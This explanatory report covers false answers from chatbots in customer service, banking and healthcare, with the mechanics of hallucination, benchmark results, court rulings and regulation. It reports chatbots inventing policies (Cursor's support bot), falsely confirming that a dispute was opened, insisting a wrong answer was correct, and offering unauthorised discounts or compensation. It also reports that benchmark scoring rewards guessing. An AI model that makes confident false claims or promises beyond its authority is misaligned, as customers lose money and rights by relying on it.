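# False answers and harmful content from chatbots in customer service, banking, online medicine and government services

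## How a service chatbot answers, and why it can be confidently wrong

A service chatbot is a program that answers questions from the public on behalf of an organisation, usually in a chat window on a website or in an app. Shops use chatbots for orders and refunds, banks for cards and accounts, health services for symptoms and appointments, and governments for taxes, benefits and permits. Many chatbots now run on a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and writes an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece by its estimated probability. The organisation that offers the chatbot to the public is called the deployer. It usually rents the model from another company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and adds its own documents, instructions and checks.

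This design can handle almost any wording of a question, but it produces false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones. People who act on a false statement can lose money, come to harm or miss the deadline for a legal claim.

### One question, from customer to reply

Suppose a bank's customer opens the chat window and asks, "Can I still dispute this card payment?" The bank's software adds standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the question and sends both to the model. These instructions describe the chatbot's job and tone, the subjects it should avoid and the cases that need a person. The customer never sees them. They make the behaviour the bank wants much more likely, but because they are only text, they do not enforce it the way program code would.

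Next, the software searches documents the bank has chosen, such as card terms and help pages, and adds the best-matching passages to the question. The model then answers from those passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search may return the passage on time limits for disputes, but it can also return last year's version or the terms of a different card.

To write a draft, the model processes the instructions, the passages and the question as one long text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one of the likely ones. If the passage gives a limit of 120 days, "120" will probably score far higher than any other number. If no passage gives a limit, some number may still score highest, because card terms nearly always have a number at that point. This procedure does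 not check whether the number is true. A draft is a grounded answer when the retrieved passages support every claim in it.

The draft may have to pass guardrails before it reaches the customer. These are checks outside the main model that can block, change or redirect a question or an answer. One guardrail might look for abusive language, while another compares the draft with the retrieved passages. A crude guardrail will also block legitimate questions because they resemble forbidden ones, which is called over-blocking. For example, it could block a message from a customer explaining that a fraudster threatened her into making a payment.

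The customer usually then receives the draft. The system may instead give no answer, because it lacks support for one or the question is out of scope (abstention), or it may pass the conversation to a member of staff (handover). The word "this" in the customer's question creates another difficulty. Unless the chatbot has access to the account, it cannot tell which payment the customer means or when it took place, so the only good reply is to ask the customer.

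Older service bots show only text that staff have written, and the legal department can read all of it before launch. A menu bot offers buttons, while a keyword bot looks for words such as "dispute" or "refund" and prints the paragraph that staff have attached to them. Such bots can give useless answers, such as the opening hours of the nearest branch when someone types "a shop charged me twice". A keyword bot can also print an outdated paragraph, but it cannot make up a time limit.

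### What counts as a hallucination

A made-up time limit is usually called a hallucination, which is a statement by a language model that is false, or unsupported by the sources it was given, and is presented as fact. Definitions vary slightly. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey of 30 studies, includes logical contradictions along with false and fabricated content. HKU Business School, at the University of Hong Kong, divides hallucinations into factual ones, which conflict with the real world, and faithfulness ones, which depart from the user's instructions or contradict the text supplied. Anyone deploying a chatbot has to worry about both, since it can be given the right document and still misreport it.

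In the dispute conversation, an invented fact would be a 90-day limit that appears in none of the bank's documents. Misuse of a source is harder to spot. The reply might quote the real limit correctly and then add that the bank will refund the money during its investigation, which is not in the passage. *警惕 AI“信口开河”* (roughly, "Beware of AI talking nonsense"), by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, gives an example from their 2025 tests of 37 Chinese and American models. They gave a model an article about antique gold and silver and asked whether it supported the statement that excavated pieces have more value than the written records. The model answered yes, but the article described what the excavated pieces contribute without ranking them above the records.

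An irrelevant answer may be true word for word, like the rules for debit cards sent to someone who paid by credit card, so definitions based on false statements don't easily cover it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) leaves such cases out of its theory of errors because the mistake depends on something that is in neither the question nor the answer. For the customer, the result is much the same as with a false answer. The remaining form is contradiction, either within the reply ("the deadline has passed, and here is how to apply") or with what the customer wrote. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although there is only one.

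Customers can also trigger a hallucination by including a mistake in the question. Jiang and colleagues used one prompt in which an imaginary user had disliked the iPhone he owned in 2000 and wanted a recommendation. No iPhone existed in 2000. One model answered that the hardware of the time had indeed been immature and suggested the "iPhone 2" of 2001. Similarly, a bank customer who mistakenly writes "since I have six months to dispute this" may get a reply that repeats the error.

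All 37 models in that study scored higher on faithfulness than on facts. The top-ranked model, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, scored 100 for faithfulness and 72 for facts. The faithfulness questions may have been easier, and the models are now old. But the pattern fits the reason for using retrieval, which is that a model repeats supplied text more reliably than it recalls facts from training.

### Why models guess

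Guessing here means giving a specific answer that is unlikely to be right. Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace the habit to two stages of developing a model.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. The paper compares writing a true statement with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine an exam in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can sit this exam: an item counts as "valid" if the model assigns it a probability above a fixed threshold, namely one divided by the number of plausible errors. The authors then prove that

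error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the exam) − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often statements above the threshold appear in the model's own output and in the training text. Both terms tend to be small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. So if a model is little better than chance at telling true from false on some subject, its error rate on the exam is close to one half, and the bound on its error rate in writing is close to one.

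Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a large model seldom gets them wrong. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can learn it only if the text contains it, preferably many times. Kalai and colleagues give a rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after pretraining. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed.

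Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears all over the internet. They are much more likely to make mistakes about facts that seldom appear there, such as one bank's dispute terms for one type of card, revised last spring. Much of what customers ask about is of this kind.

The proof covers models straight after pretraining and assumes that their training text contains no errors, though real training text does. It does not show that every chatbot must hallucinate. The paper describes a system, similar to the old keyword bot, that never would. It answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

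In the next stage, post-training, developers turn the raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. They judge their progress largely by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave credit for correct answers but not for "I don't know". The tenth used a language model to score the answers, and its marking guide could rate an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

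If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, and a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If the benchmark also deducts three points for each wrong answer, the same guess earns an average of 0.3 − (0.7 × 3) = −1.8 points, and declining to answer is better unless the chance of being right exceeds 75%. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that benchmarks state such a threshold explicitly in the question. For a threshold t, the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1−t), which is one point at 50% and nine at 90%.

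OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three columns of the table show the models' scores per 100 questions under different scoring rules.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | 1 point off per error | 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
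| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| A program that always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a leaderboard of right answers, o4-mini comes first. It also gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model, and once each error costs a full point, the program that always declines beats both. (The penalties are hypothetical, and a model with notice of them might have answered differently.)

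The argument about benchmarks is less secure than the mathematics. It is hard to dispute that current scoring rewards guessing, but the paper includes no test of how much less a model would guess if it were retrained under other scoring rules. Lamba and colleagues point to other causes as well, including bias and gaps in the training data, and factors that arise when the model answers, such as an ambiguous context or randomness in picking each token.

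### Why the wording gives no warning

A model can lack a particular fact and still write a fluent sentence about it, because fluency depends on common patterns it has learned. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Each date is plausible on its own, and a customer, who normally asks only once, would not see the conflicting answers that show the model is guessing.

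A model may well contain information about how likely it is to be wrong that doesn't appear in its written answer. The probabilities that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and matched it less closely afterwards. Researchers have also found signals of likely error in models' internal activity.

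*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people read language models' answers and explanations, then judged how likely each answer was to be correct. They overestimated the answers' accuracy when the explanations were in the models' default style. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment used quiz-like questions, and a customer with money at stake may read more carefully. But customers who ask about a bank's rules usually don't know them, so they may still miss an error.

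### How often current models do it

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, covers business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the benchmark has 3,000 open-answer questions, which models answer without tools, so they cannot look anything up. The company defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

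Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the current leaderboard, answering 79% of the questions correctly at its highest setting. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is 67, so it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. It declined or was partly right on the remaining 9% or so. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get fully right, is therefore a little over half. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rates, at 4% each. A low rate does not prove that a model has broad knowledge. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, but is very small, judging by the 1.7 billion parameters in its name. OpenAI explains that this can happen because a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how far its answer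 can be trusted.

The tendency to guess can rise or fall separately from knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, with accuracy up by four points. Claude Fable 5.1 moved the other way the same month. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and its hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. Worked out over all the questions, wrong answers went from about 22 in every 100 to about 24, and the net score did not move. A deployer who had upgraded for the sake of accuracy would have bought slightly more false answers as well. (The September results come from an earlier set of questions and are not comparable with the current board.)

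A hallucination rate means little without its definition. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that on the day GPT-6 Astra launched, OpenAI's announcement first put the model's rate at 4.2% and a few hours later at 2%. The same revision lowered the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. Artificial Analysis reports 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol. None of these numbers is a forecast for a bank's chatbot, which gets easier questions than those in a hard benchmark and has documents to work from.

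Models have improved. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored barely above zero, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 4's rate is 4%. The questions have changed since then, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

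Better models alone will not remove the problem. Retrieval supplies many of the missing facts, but as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that has learned to guess will still tend to guess when the search finds nothing useful. Some questions also cannot be answered from any document. If a customer has not said which payment she means, even a model that remembers the bank's terms perfectly has to ask her or decline to answer.

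## Who is responsible for a wrong answer

The customer who acted on a false answer is usually the first to lose money. She can try to recover it from the organization that deployed the chatbot, which may in turn try to recover it from the company that built the chatbot or supplied the model. Few courts have ruled on such claims. In the two best-documented cases about a company's own website chatbot, one Canadian and one German, the company lost. Banks and health services also answer to regulators.

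### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Canadian case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024 BCCRT 149), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

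The chatbot's answer was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to another page of the site, where Air Canada stated that it did not accept requests after the trip. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day. An employee told him the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule on late requests. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused it, though one of its staff later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

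Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground for the claim. The tribunal treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements in Canadian law:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care. The commercial relationship between an airline and its passenger was enough for this.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own policy page.
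3. The company made the statement negligently. Air Canada pointed to the correct page, but did not explain why customers should trust that page over the chatbot, or why they should check one part of its website against another.
4. The customer reasonably relied on it. Moffatt had no way of knowing that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.
5. The reliance caused a loss. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

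Air Canada offered no other figure for the reduced fare, so the tribunal used $380, added taxes and charges, and awarded the difference from what Moffatt had paid, which it put at $650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (The decision contains two slips in addition. Its own figures give damages of $670.88.)

Air Canada said it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, so the airline's best-known argument is partly his paraphrase. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because a chatbot is just part of the company's website, and the company is responsible for everything on the site.

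The ruling has less legal weight than its fame suggests. Business Law Today points out that the small-claims tribunal that issued it is not a court, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Air Canada also argued that the terms of its tariff protected it, but never filed them, so he could not consider whether a contract term might have excluded liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email exchange among legal scholars, Low (2024) asked whether such a term would survive scrutiny if used against a consumer, which the ruling does not settle.

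The tribunal did not examine how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada gave it no information about it. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the chatbot's reply may well have been text that staff had written for an older kind of bot. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision does not show what would happen to a company that could prove it had tested its chatbot carefully.

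### The German clinic

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in a case about a newer kind of chatbot, used by the beauty clinic Aesthetify. The judgment is available from the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which brought the case. The clinic's managing directors appear in public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. In April 2025 the chatbot was asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered yes. Asked two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments". Neither man had completed specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist.

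According to the clinic, a contractor had built the chatbot using only the clinic's web pages and FAQs, which did not contain the false claim. If so, the chatbot made up the answer despite having accurate sources. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could establish why it had given a particular answer, and that the mistake was unforeseeable.

The court rejected all of the clinic's arguments. It regarded the chatbot as a technical tool the clinic used to communicate with potential patients, so the answers were the clinic's own commercial conduct. After the complaint, the clinic had easily stopped the false answers by adding an instruction to the prompt and a filter that suppressed the word *Facharzt* (specialist), and the court took this as proof of control. The foreseeability argument did not apply, because it concerns cases where a company answers for someone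 else's breach. The court added that this argument would have failed anyway, because people considering cosmetic treatment will obviously ask about a doctor's qualifications, and the clinic should have made sure before launch that the chatbot answered correctly. The court did not decide whether the same applies when a user provokes a false answer with a loaded question.

Unlike Moffatt, the association sued under Germany's law on unfair competition, so it did not have to prove that any patient had lost money. It won €260 in costs and an order against repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final in June 2026, because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

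DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots tell visitors, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. Two cases are thin support for a trend, and DLA Piper notes that neither came from a high-level court. As of June 2026, the firm knew of no similar US ruling. A California statute passed in 2025, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault.

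### General assistants and service channels

A court in China sided with the provider. Song and Wu (2026), writing for *People's Court Daily*, describe a user who asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university in June 2025 and got wrong information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot repeated that its answer was correct and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation for any error. After the user showed it the university's admissions information, the chatbot replied that it had been wrong and suggested a lawsuit in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost, and neither side appealed.

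The court gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the provider. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot act as anyone's agent. The provider had not used the chatbot to set or convey such a promise. It had also never indicated that generated content would bind it. Neither social nor commercial custom gave the user good reason to rely on a promise that the model had generated at random.

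The court treated the wrong information about the campus as a separate issue and asked whether the provider had been at fault. It found that the provider had warned users prominently and used common methods of improving accuracy, including retrieval-augmented generation, and that the user had not proved any loss. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) adds that the court thought nobody could feasibly check every answer of an assistant that takes questions on any subject. Services in fields such as healthcare or counselling would have to meet a higher standard.

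This reasoning does little to help an airline whose own chatbot misstates its refund rules. A general assistant answers questions about everything, mostly about facts that other organisations control. A service chatbot covers a much narrower range, and the company knows the right answers because it wrote the rules. Customers also use it to act on the reply, for example by booking a flight. The Hamm ruling rests mainly on the clinic's control over its own chatbot, but the court also found that the question about qualifications was predictable and the error easy to prevent, which fits this contrast.

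A chatbot's promises are harder to judge than the information it gives. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a social media post about a customer who spent an hour persuading a small British shop's chatbot to give a discount. The chatbot produced a code for 80% off, the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, and the order was cancelled. Hinojosa discusses the case in terms of apparent authority, a doctrine that can bind a company to a deal an agent made without permission if the company's own conduct made the agent's authority look real. A customer who asks one plain question about refunds has a much better claim to have been misled than one who has bargained with a program for an hour. There is no ruling on this story, and the post may not be accurate.

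Providers of general services can still be liable to people or companies that their systems make false statements about. In LG München I (2026), the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop associating a publishing house with scams in the AI summaries above its search results. Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites. The court found that the summaries contained connections that appeared on none of the linked pages, and treated them as Google's own statements. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) reports a similar outcome in a Hamburg case over the Grok chatbot's false claim on X that an association received government money.

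### What a disclaimer can do

Many chat windows carry a warning such as "answers may contain errors". In a claim like Moffatt's, such a warning could affect whether the customer's reliance was reasonable. The Hangzhou court treated the provider's warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat itself as evidence of reasonable care. It also expected immediate warnings when a user had a major interest at stake. Ivy Liang, in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, concludes that Chinese providers with conspicuous, repeated warnings and reasonable safeguards have so far defended claims successfully.

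The German courts were less receptive to the argument that users should know AI makes mistakes or check its answers. When Aesthetify argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes, the Hamm court replied that many consumers place particular trust in computer-generated answers, and that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted them. In Munich, Google argued that users could check the links. The court answered that being able to disprove a statement does not normally remove liability for it, and that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The chatbot's reply to Moffatt also linked to the correct page, but the airline was still held liable.

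But none of these three cases tested the effect of a prominent warning in a company's own chat window. Air Canada pointed to the correct page on its website, Aesthetify relied on what the public supposedly knows, and the Munich court remarked that nothing in Google's summary suggested it was unreliable. A clear warning might therefore change the outcome of a negligence claim. It would probably matter less under a law like Germany's, where the issue is whether a statement is likely to mislead consumers.

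If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she has 90 days to request a refund, she can't tell from a general notice about errors that this deadline is wrong. A line such as "Please confirm this deadline with our refunds team before you book" shows her how to check, but the company then loses part of the saving that the chatbot was meant to bring.

### Product liability and disclosure in the EU

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original date, which was one day later.

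Software now counts as a product, even when customers only use it online, but information does not, according to the recitals (the law's explanatory introduction) reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. A chatbot program is therefore a product, but a company could argue that a false sentence from it is only information. Courts will have to decide whether that argument is right.

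The Directive will not help with most customer-service mistakes, because it does not cover purely financial loss. It provides compensation for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A customer who overpaid for a fare, as Moffatt did, would still have to rely on national law. A patient injured after following a chatbot's advice on a dose might have a claim under the Directive. That claim could be brought against the deployer instead of the software developer, since a deployer that has a chatbot built and presents it as its own product may count as the manufacturer.

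Under a separate rule in the EU's AI Act, customers must be told clearly that they are dealing with a chatbot. The rule applies from August 2026, according to bz.nl's *AP and ACM concerned about AI chatbots*, which reports the views of the Dutch data protection and consumer authorities. This disclosure does not warn customers that the chatbot's answers may be wrong. If the Hamm court is right about how people see computers, it may even make some customers more trusting. Dutch law also requires online businesses to offer a direct means of contact.

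### Contracts and insurance

A customer's claim is separate from how the companies involved divide liability among themselves. In the Hamm case, the clinic was held responsible for the contractor that built its chatbot. Whether the clinic could recover anything from the contractor would depend on their contract.

Contracts between a business and its chatbot vendor divide liability mainly through three kinds of clause. A warranty is a promise about how the product will perform. An indemnity obliges one party to cover certain claims against the other, and a liability cap limits how much a party has to pay. Suppose a shop pays a vendor €50,000 a year for a chatbot, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. The chatbot misstates the deadline for returns, and 2,000 customers lose €60 each, so the shop owes them €120,000. Even if the vendor accepts full blame, it pays only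 €50,000, and the shop must cover the other €70,000. The vendor may face a similar cap in its own contract with the company that supplies the model.

These clauses divide the loss between businesses but do not take away the customer's rights. Reed Smith notes that companies cannot use a contract to exclude or limit their liability under the Product Liability Directive.

A vendor may also advertise 99% accuracy or answers "free of hallucinations". A deployer should treat such claims as sales material unless the contract defines an error, specifies who measures accuracy and on which questions, and requires the vendor to pay if it misses the target. The choice of test and definition can change the result greatly, as it did with the published hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra.

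Insurance can cover some of the remaining loss, depending on the policy. Cover for data breaches may not extend to wrong answers, and cover for negligent advice may exclude advice from software. The deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, can matter just as much. If the shop's deductible is €10,000, the insurer pays €60,000 of the remaining €70,000 when the policy treats the 2,000 complaints as one event, but nothing when it treats them as separate claims of €60.

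A deployer that wants money from a vendor or an insurer will need to show what the chatbot told customers and which version was running. Liang recommends keeping incident logs and dated versions of on-screen warnings. In Moffatt's case, the evidence of what the chatbot had written was the customer's screenshot.

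## Judging the risk in customer service and banking

Before launch, a deployer should sort the possible errors by what happens to a customer who believes them. An overall error rate gives the same weight to a wrong answer about a branch's opening hours, which can waste a trip, and one about the deadline for disputing a payment, which can cost a customer hundreds of pounds.

| Error | What the chatbot might write | What can follow |
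|---|---|---|
| Invented policy | "Only members can get refunds" | The customer gives up a refund the company owes her |
| Unauthorised promise | "The money will be back by Friday" | She spends money she does not have, or the company has to honour the promise |
| Admission of liability | "This was our fault" | She quotes it in a claim, whether or not it is true |
| Wrong fee or rate | "Transfers abroad are free" | She picks the wrong account and pays the fee on every transfer |
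| Wrong deadline or dispute right | "You have 120 days" | Her right expires before she uses it |

A company can usually correct a wrong fee with a refund if someone notices the mistake. A customer's expired right is harder to restore, because the deadline may come from a law or a card network rather than the company.

Rare errors can matter more than common ones. Suppose a bank's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month about opening hours and gets 2% of them wrong, at a cost of £5 each to the customers. It also answers 10,000 questions about disputes and gets 0.2% wrong, at £400 each. The 200 errors about opening hours cost £1,000 and the 20 errors about disputes cost £8,000. (The same costs can help the bank decide how sure the chatbot should be before it answers at all.)

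### An invented policy at Cursor

Chatbot errors in the customer's favour tend to be noticed, because people like Moffatt claim the refund they expected. When a chatbot describes the rules as stricter than they are, the error may never be noticed, because the customer gives up.

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding assistant from the start-up Anysphere, noticed that the program logged them out when they switched between devices. One of them wrote to customer support and got an email from a chatbot called "Sam", which falsely stated that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek.

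Goldman (2025) writes in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the user posted about it on Hacker News and Reddit, and that reports of cancelled subscriptions followed. Nobody has published a count of the cancellations. Co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit for the "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

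The chatbot would have done much less damage by saying "I don't know why this is happening." Customers who think a bug is a rule have a reason to look for another product instead of waiting for a repair. A false explanation can also hide the bug from the company, because support staff may treat the complaint as answered.

Cursor's customers are programmers who share their experiences online, so the mistake came out within days. Bank customers ask about their own accounts in private, so someone who gets a false answer about a dispute may never learn that the bank told another customer the opposite.

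### One disputed payment

If a shop in the United States charges a customer's debit card $600 instead of $60, Regulation E, the US rules on electronic payments, gives the customer 60 days from the date the bank sends the statement to report the error. The bank then has ten business days to investigate, or up to 90 days for a debit card payment in a shop if it credits the disputed amount to the customer's account within those ten days.

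On day 40 she tells the bank's chatbot about the charge. It replies that it has opened a dispute and that she will get a temporary credit within 48 hours. Neither statement is true, because the chatbot has no connection to the bank's dispute system. On day 45 her rent payment fails because she doesn't have enough money in her account, and the bank charges a $35 fee.

The bank's ten business days run out around day 54. Regulation E allows customers to give notice orally or in writing, so her chat message probably counted, and the bank is now in breach, though nobody on its disputes team knows there is a dispute. When she phones on day 70, the employee finds nothing on file, treats the call as her first report and tells her she is ten days too late. She is now short $575, and the chat log is her proof that she reported the error in time.

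A wrong deadline could have left her worse off. If the chatbot had told her on day 40 that she had 120 days, she might have waited until day 70 to report the overcharge. The bank would then have had no duty under the dispute rules to investigate it, and she would have had to base a claim on the chatbot's false answer.

The false confirmation resembles a real complaint. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, quotes a customer whose bank promised over chat to open a dispute and give conditional credit within 48 hours. No dispute appeared, and the following week a second chat agent confirmed that the first had not opened one. The second agent made the same promise but could not supply a case number. After another 48 hours, the customer was chatting with a third agent. It is unclear from the complaint whether these agents were people or programs.

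The missing case number suggests a simple safeguard. The bank's dispute software can send the confirmation, including the case number, and a guardrail can stop the chatbot from confirming a dispute in its own words.

### What the CFPB report is worth today

The CFPB estimated that about 37% of the US population used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and found that the ten largest commercial banks all had one. The chatbots saved roughly $0.70 per conversation. The agency also described customers stuck in "doom loops", unable to reach a person. One customer with a card payment due that day made no progress with the virtual assistant and expected a late fee.

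Most of the industry then used menu or keyword bots, and the complaints date from 2020 to early 2023, so they are weak evidence of how often a current language model gets an answer wrong. The report's concern about disputes remains more relevant. It warned that a bot might recognise a dispute only if the customer used particular words. A language model can handle far more wordings, but it can also write that it has opened a dispute when it has not.

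The report was never binding; one of its endnotes states that it imposes no obligations. The CFPB now labels the press release announcing it as archived content that may be outdated. In May 2025 the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents. The chatbot report is not on the list in the Federal Register (2025), but the notice says that the CFPB is reducing its enforcement to what statutes require. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated in April 2026, adds that the agency has dismissed most of its enforcement actions.

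The laws behind the report still apply. State attorneys general can bring cases under federal consumer finance law, other federal regulators also supervise banks, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices. A US bank whose chatbot loses track of customers' disputes has the same legal duties as in 2023, but less reason to expect scrutiny from the CFPB.

### What regulators in Britain, Singapore and Hong Kong expect

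Regulators in these three places hold a bank responsible for what its AI does. They differ in how much they spell out.

Britain has no separate AI rulebook for banks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies on the Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including information they can understand and support that meets their needs. The FCA's *Mills Review*, published in July 2026, calls this approach the right basis for AI and cautions against rushing to write rules. According to Grant Thornton's *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework*, the review leaves firms responsible for customer outcomes even when an AI system acts autonomously. A British bank could therefore struggle to defend a chatbot that regularly misdirects people with disputes, even if the bank's help pages are correct.

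Freshfields (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee urged the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, covering consumer protection and the assurance expected from senior managers. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) describes the publication as help with applying the existing rules. O'Hanlon (2026) reports that the FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers.

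In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* that firms must communicate transparently about these agents. A chatbot that opens a dispute itself, instead of explaining how to do so, would probably count as an AI agent.

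The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and every kind of AI. MAS calls for clear accountability and for risk management that is proportionate to the risk and continues throughout a system's life, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that banks are also responsible for AI that other companies develop, operate or provide. This applies to a bank that uses a model from OpenAI or Google.

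None of this has taken effect yet. The oversight requirements start in October 2027 and the controls on individual systems in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Tan's (2026) *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* reports that MAS also plans to consult on agents in 2027. In the meantime, banks can use their industry association's March 2026 handbook on guardrails for generative AI, described in Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*.

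Hong Kong's principles are older but deal most directly with chatbots. *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a letter to banks from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, makes the board and senior management accountable for all of the AI's decisions. They must define the chatbot's purpose to prevent other uses, and tell customers that it is generative AI and what its limitations are. Early in a launch, a person must keep control of the process to ensure that the outputs are accurate. As far as practicable, customers should also be able to opt out and ask for a person, or at least request a review.

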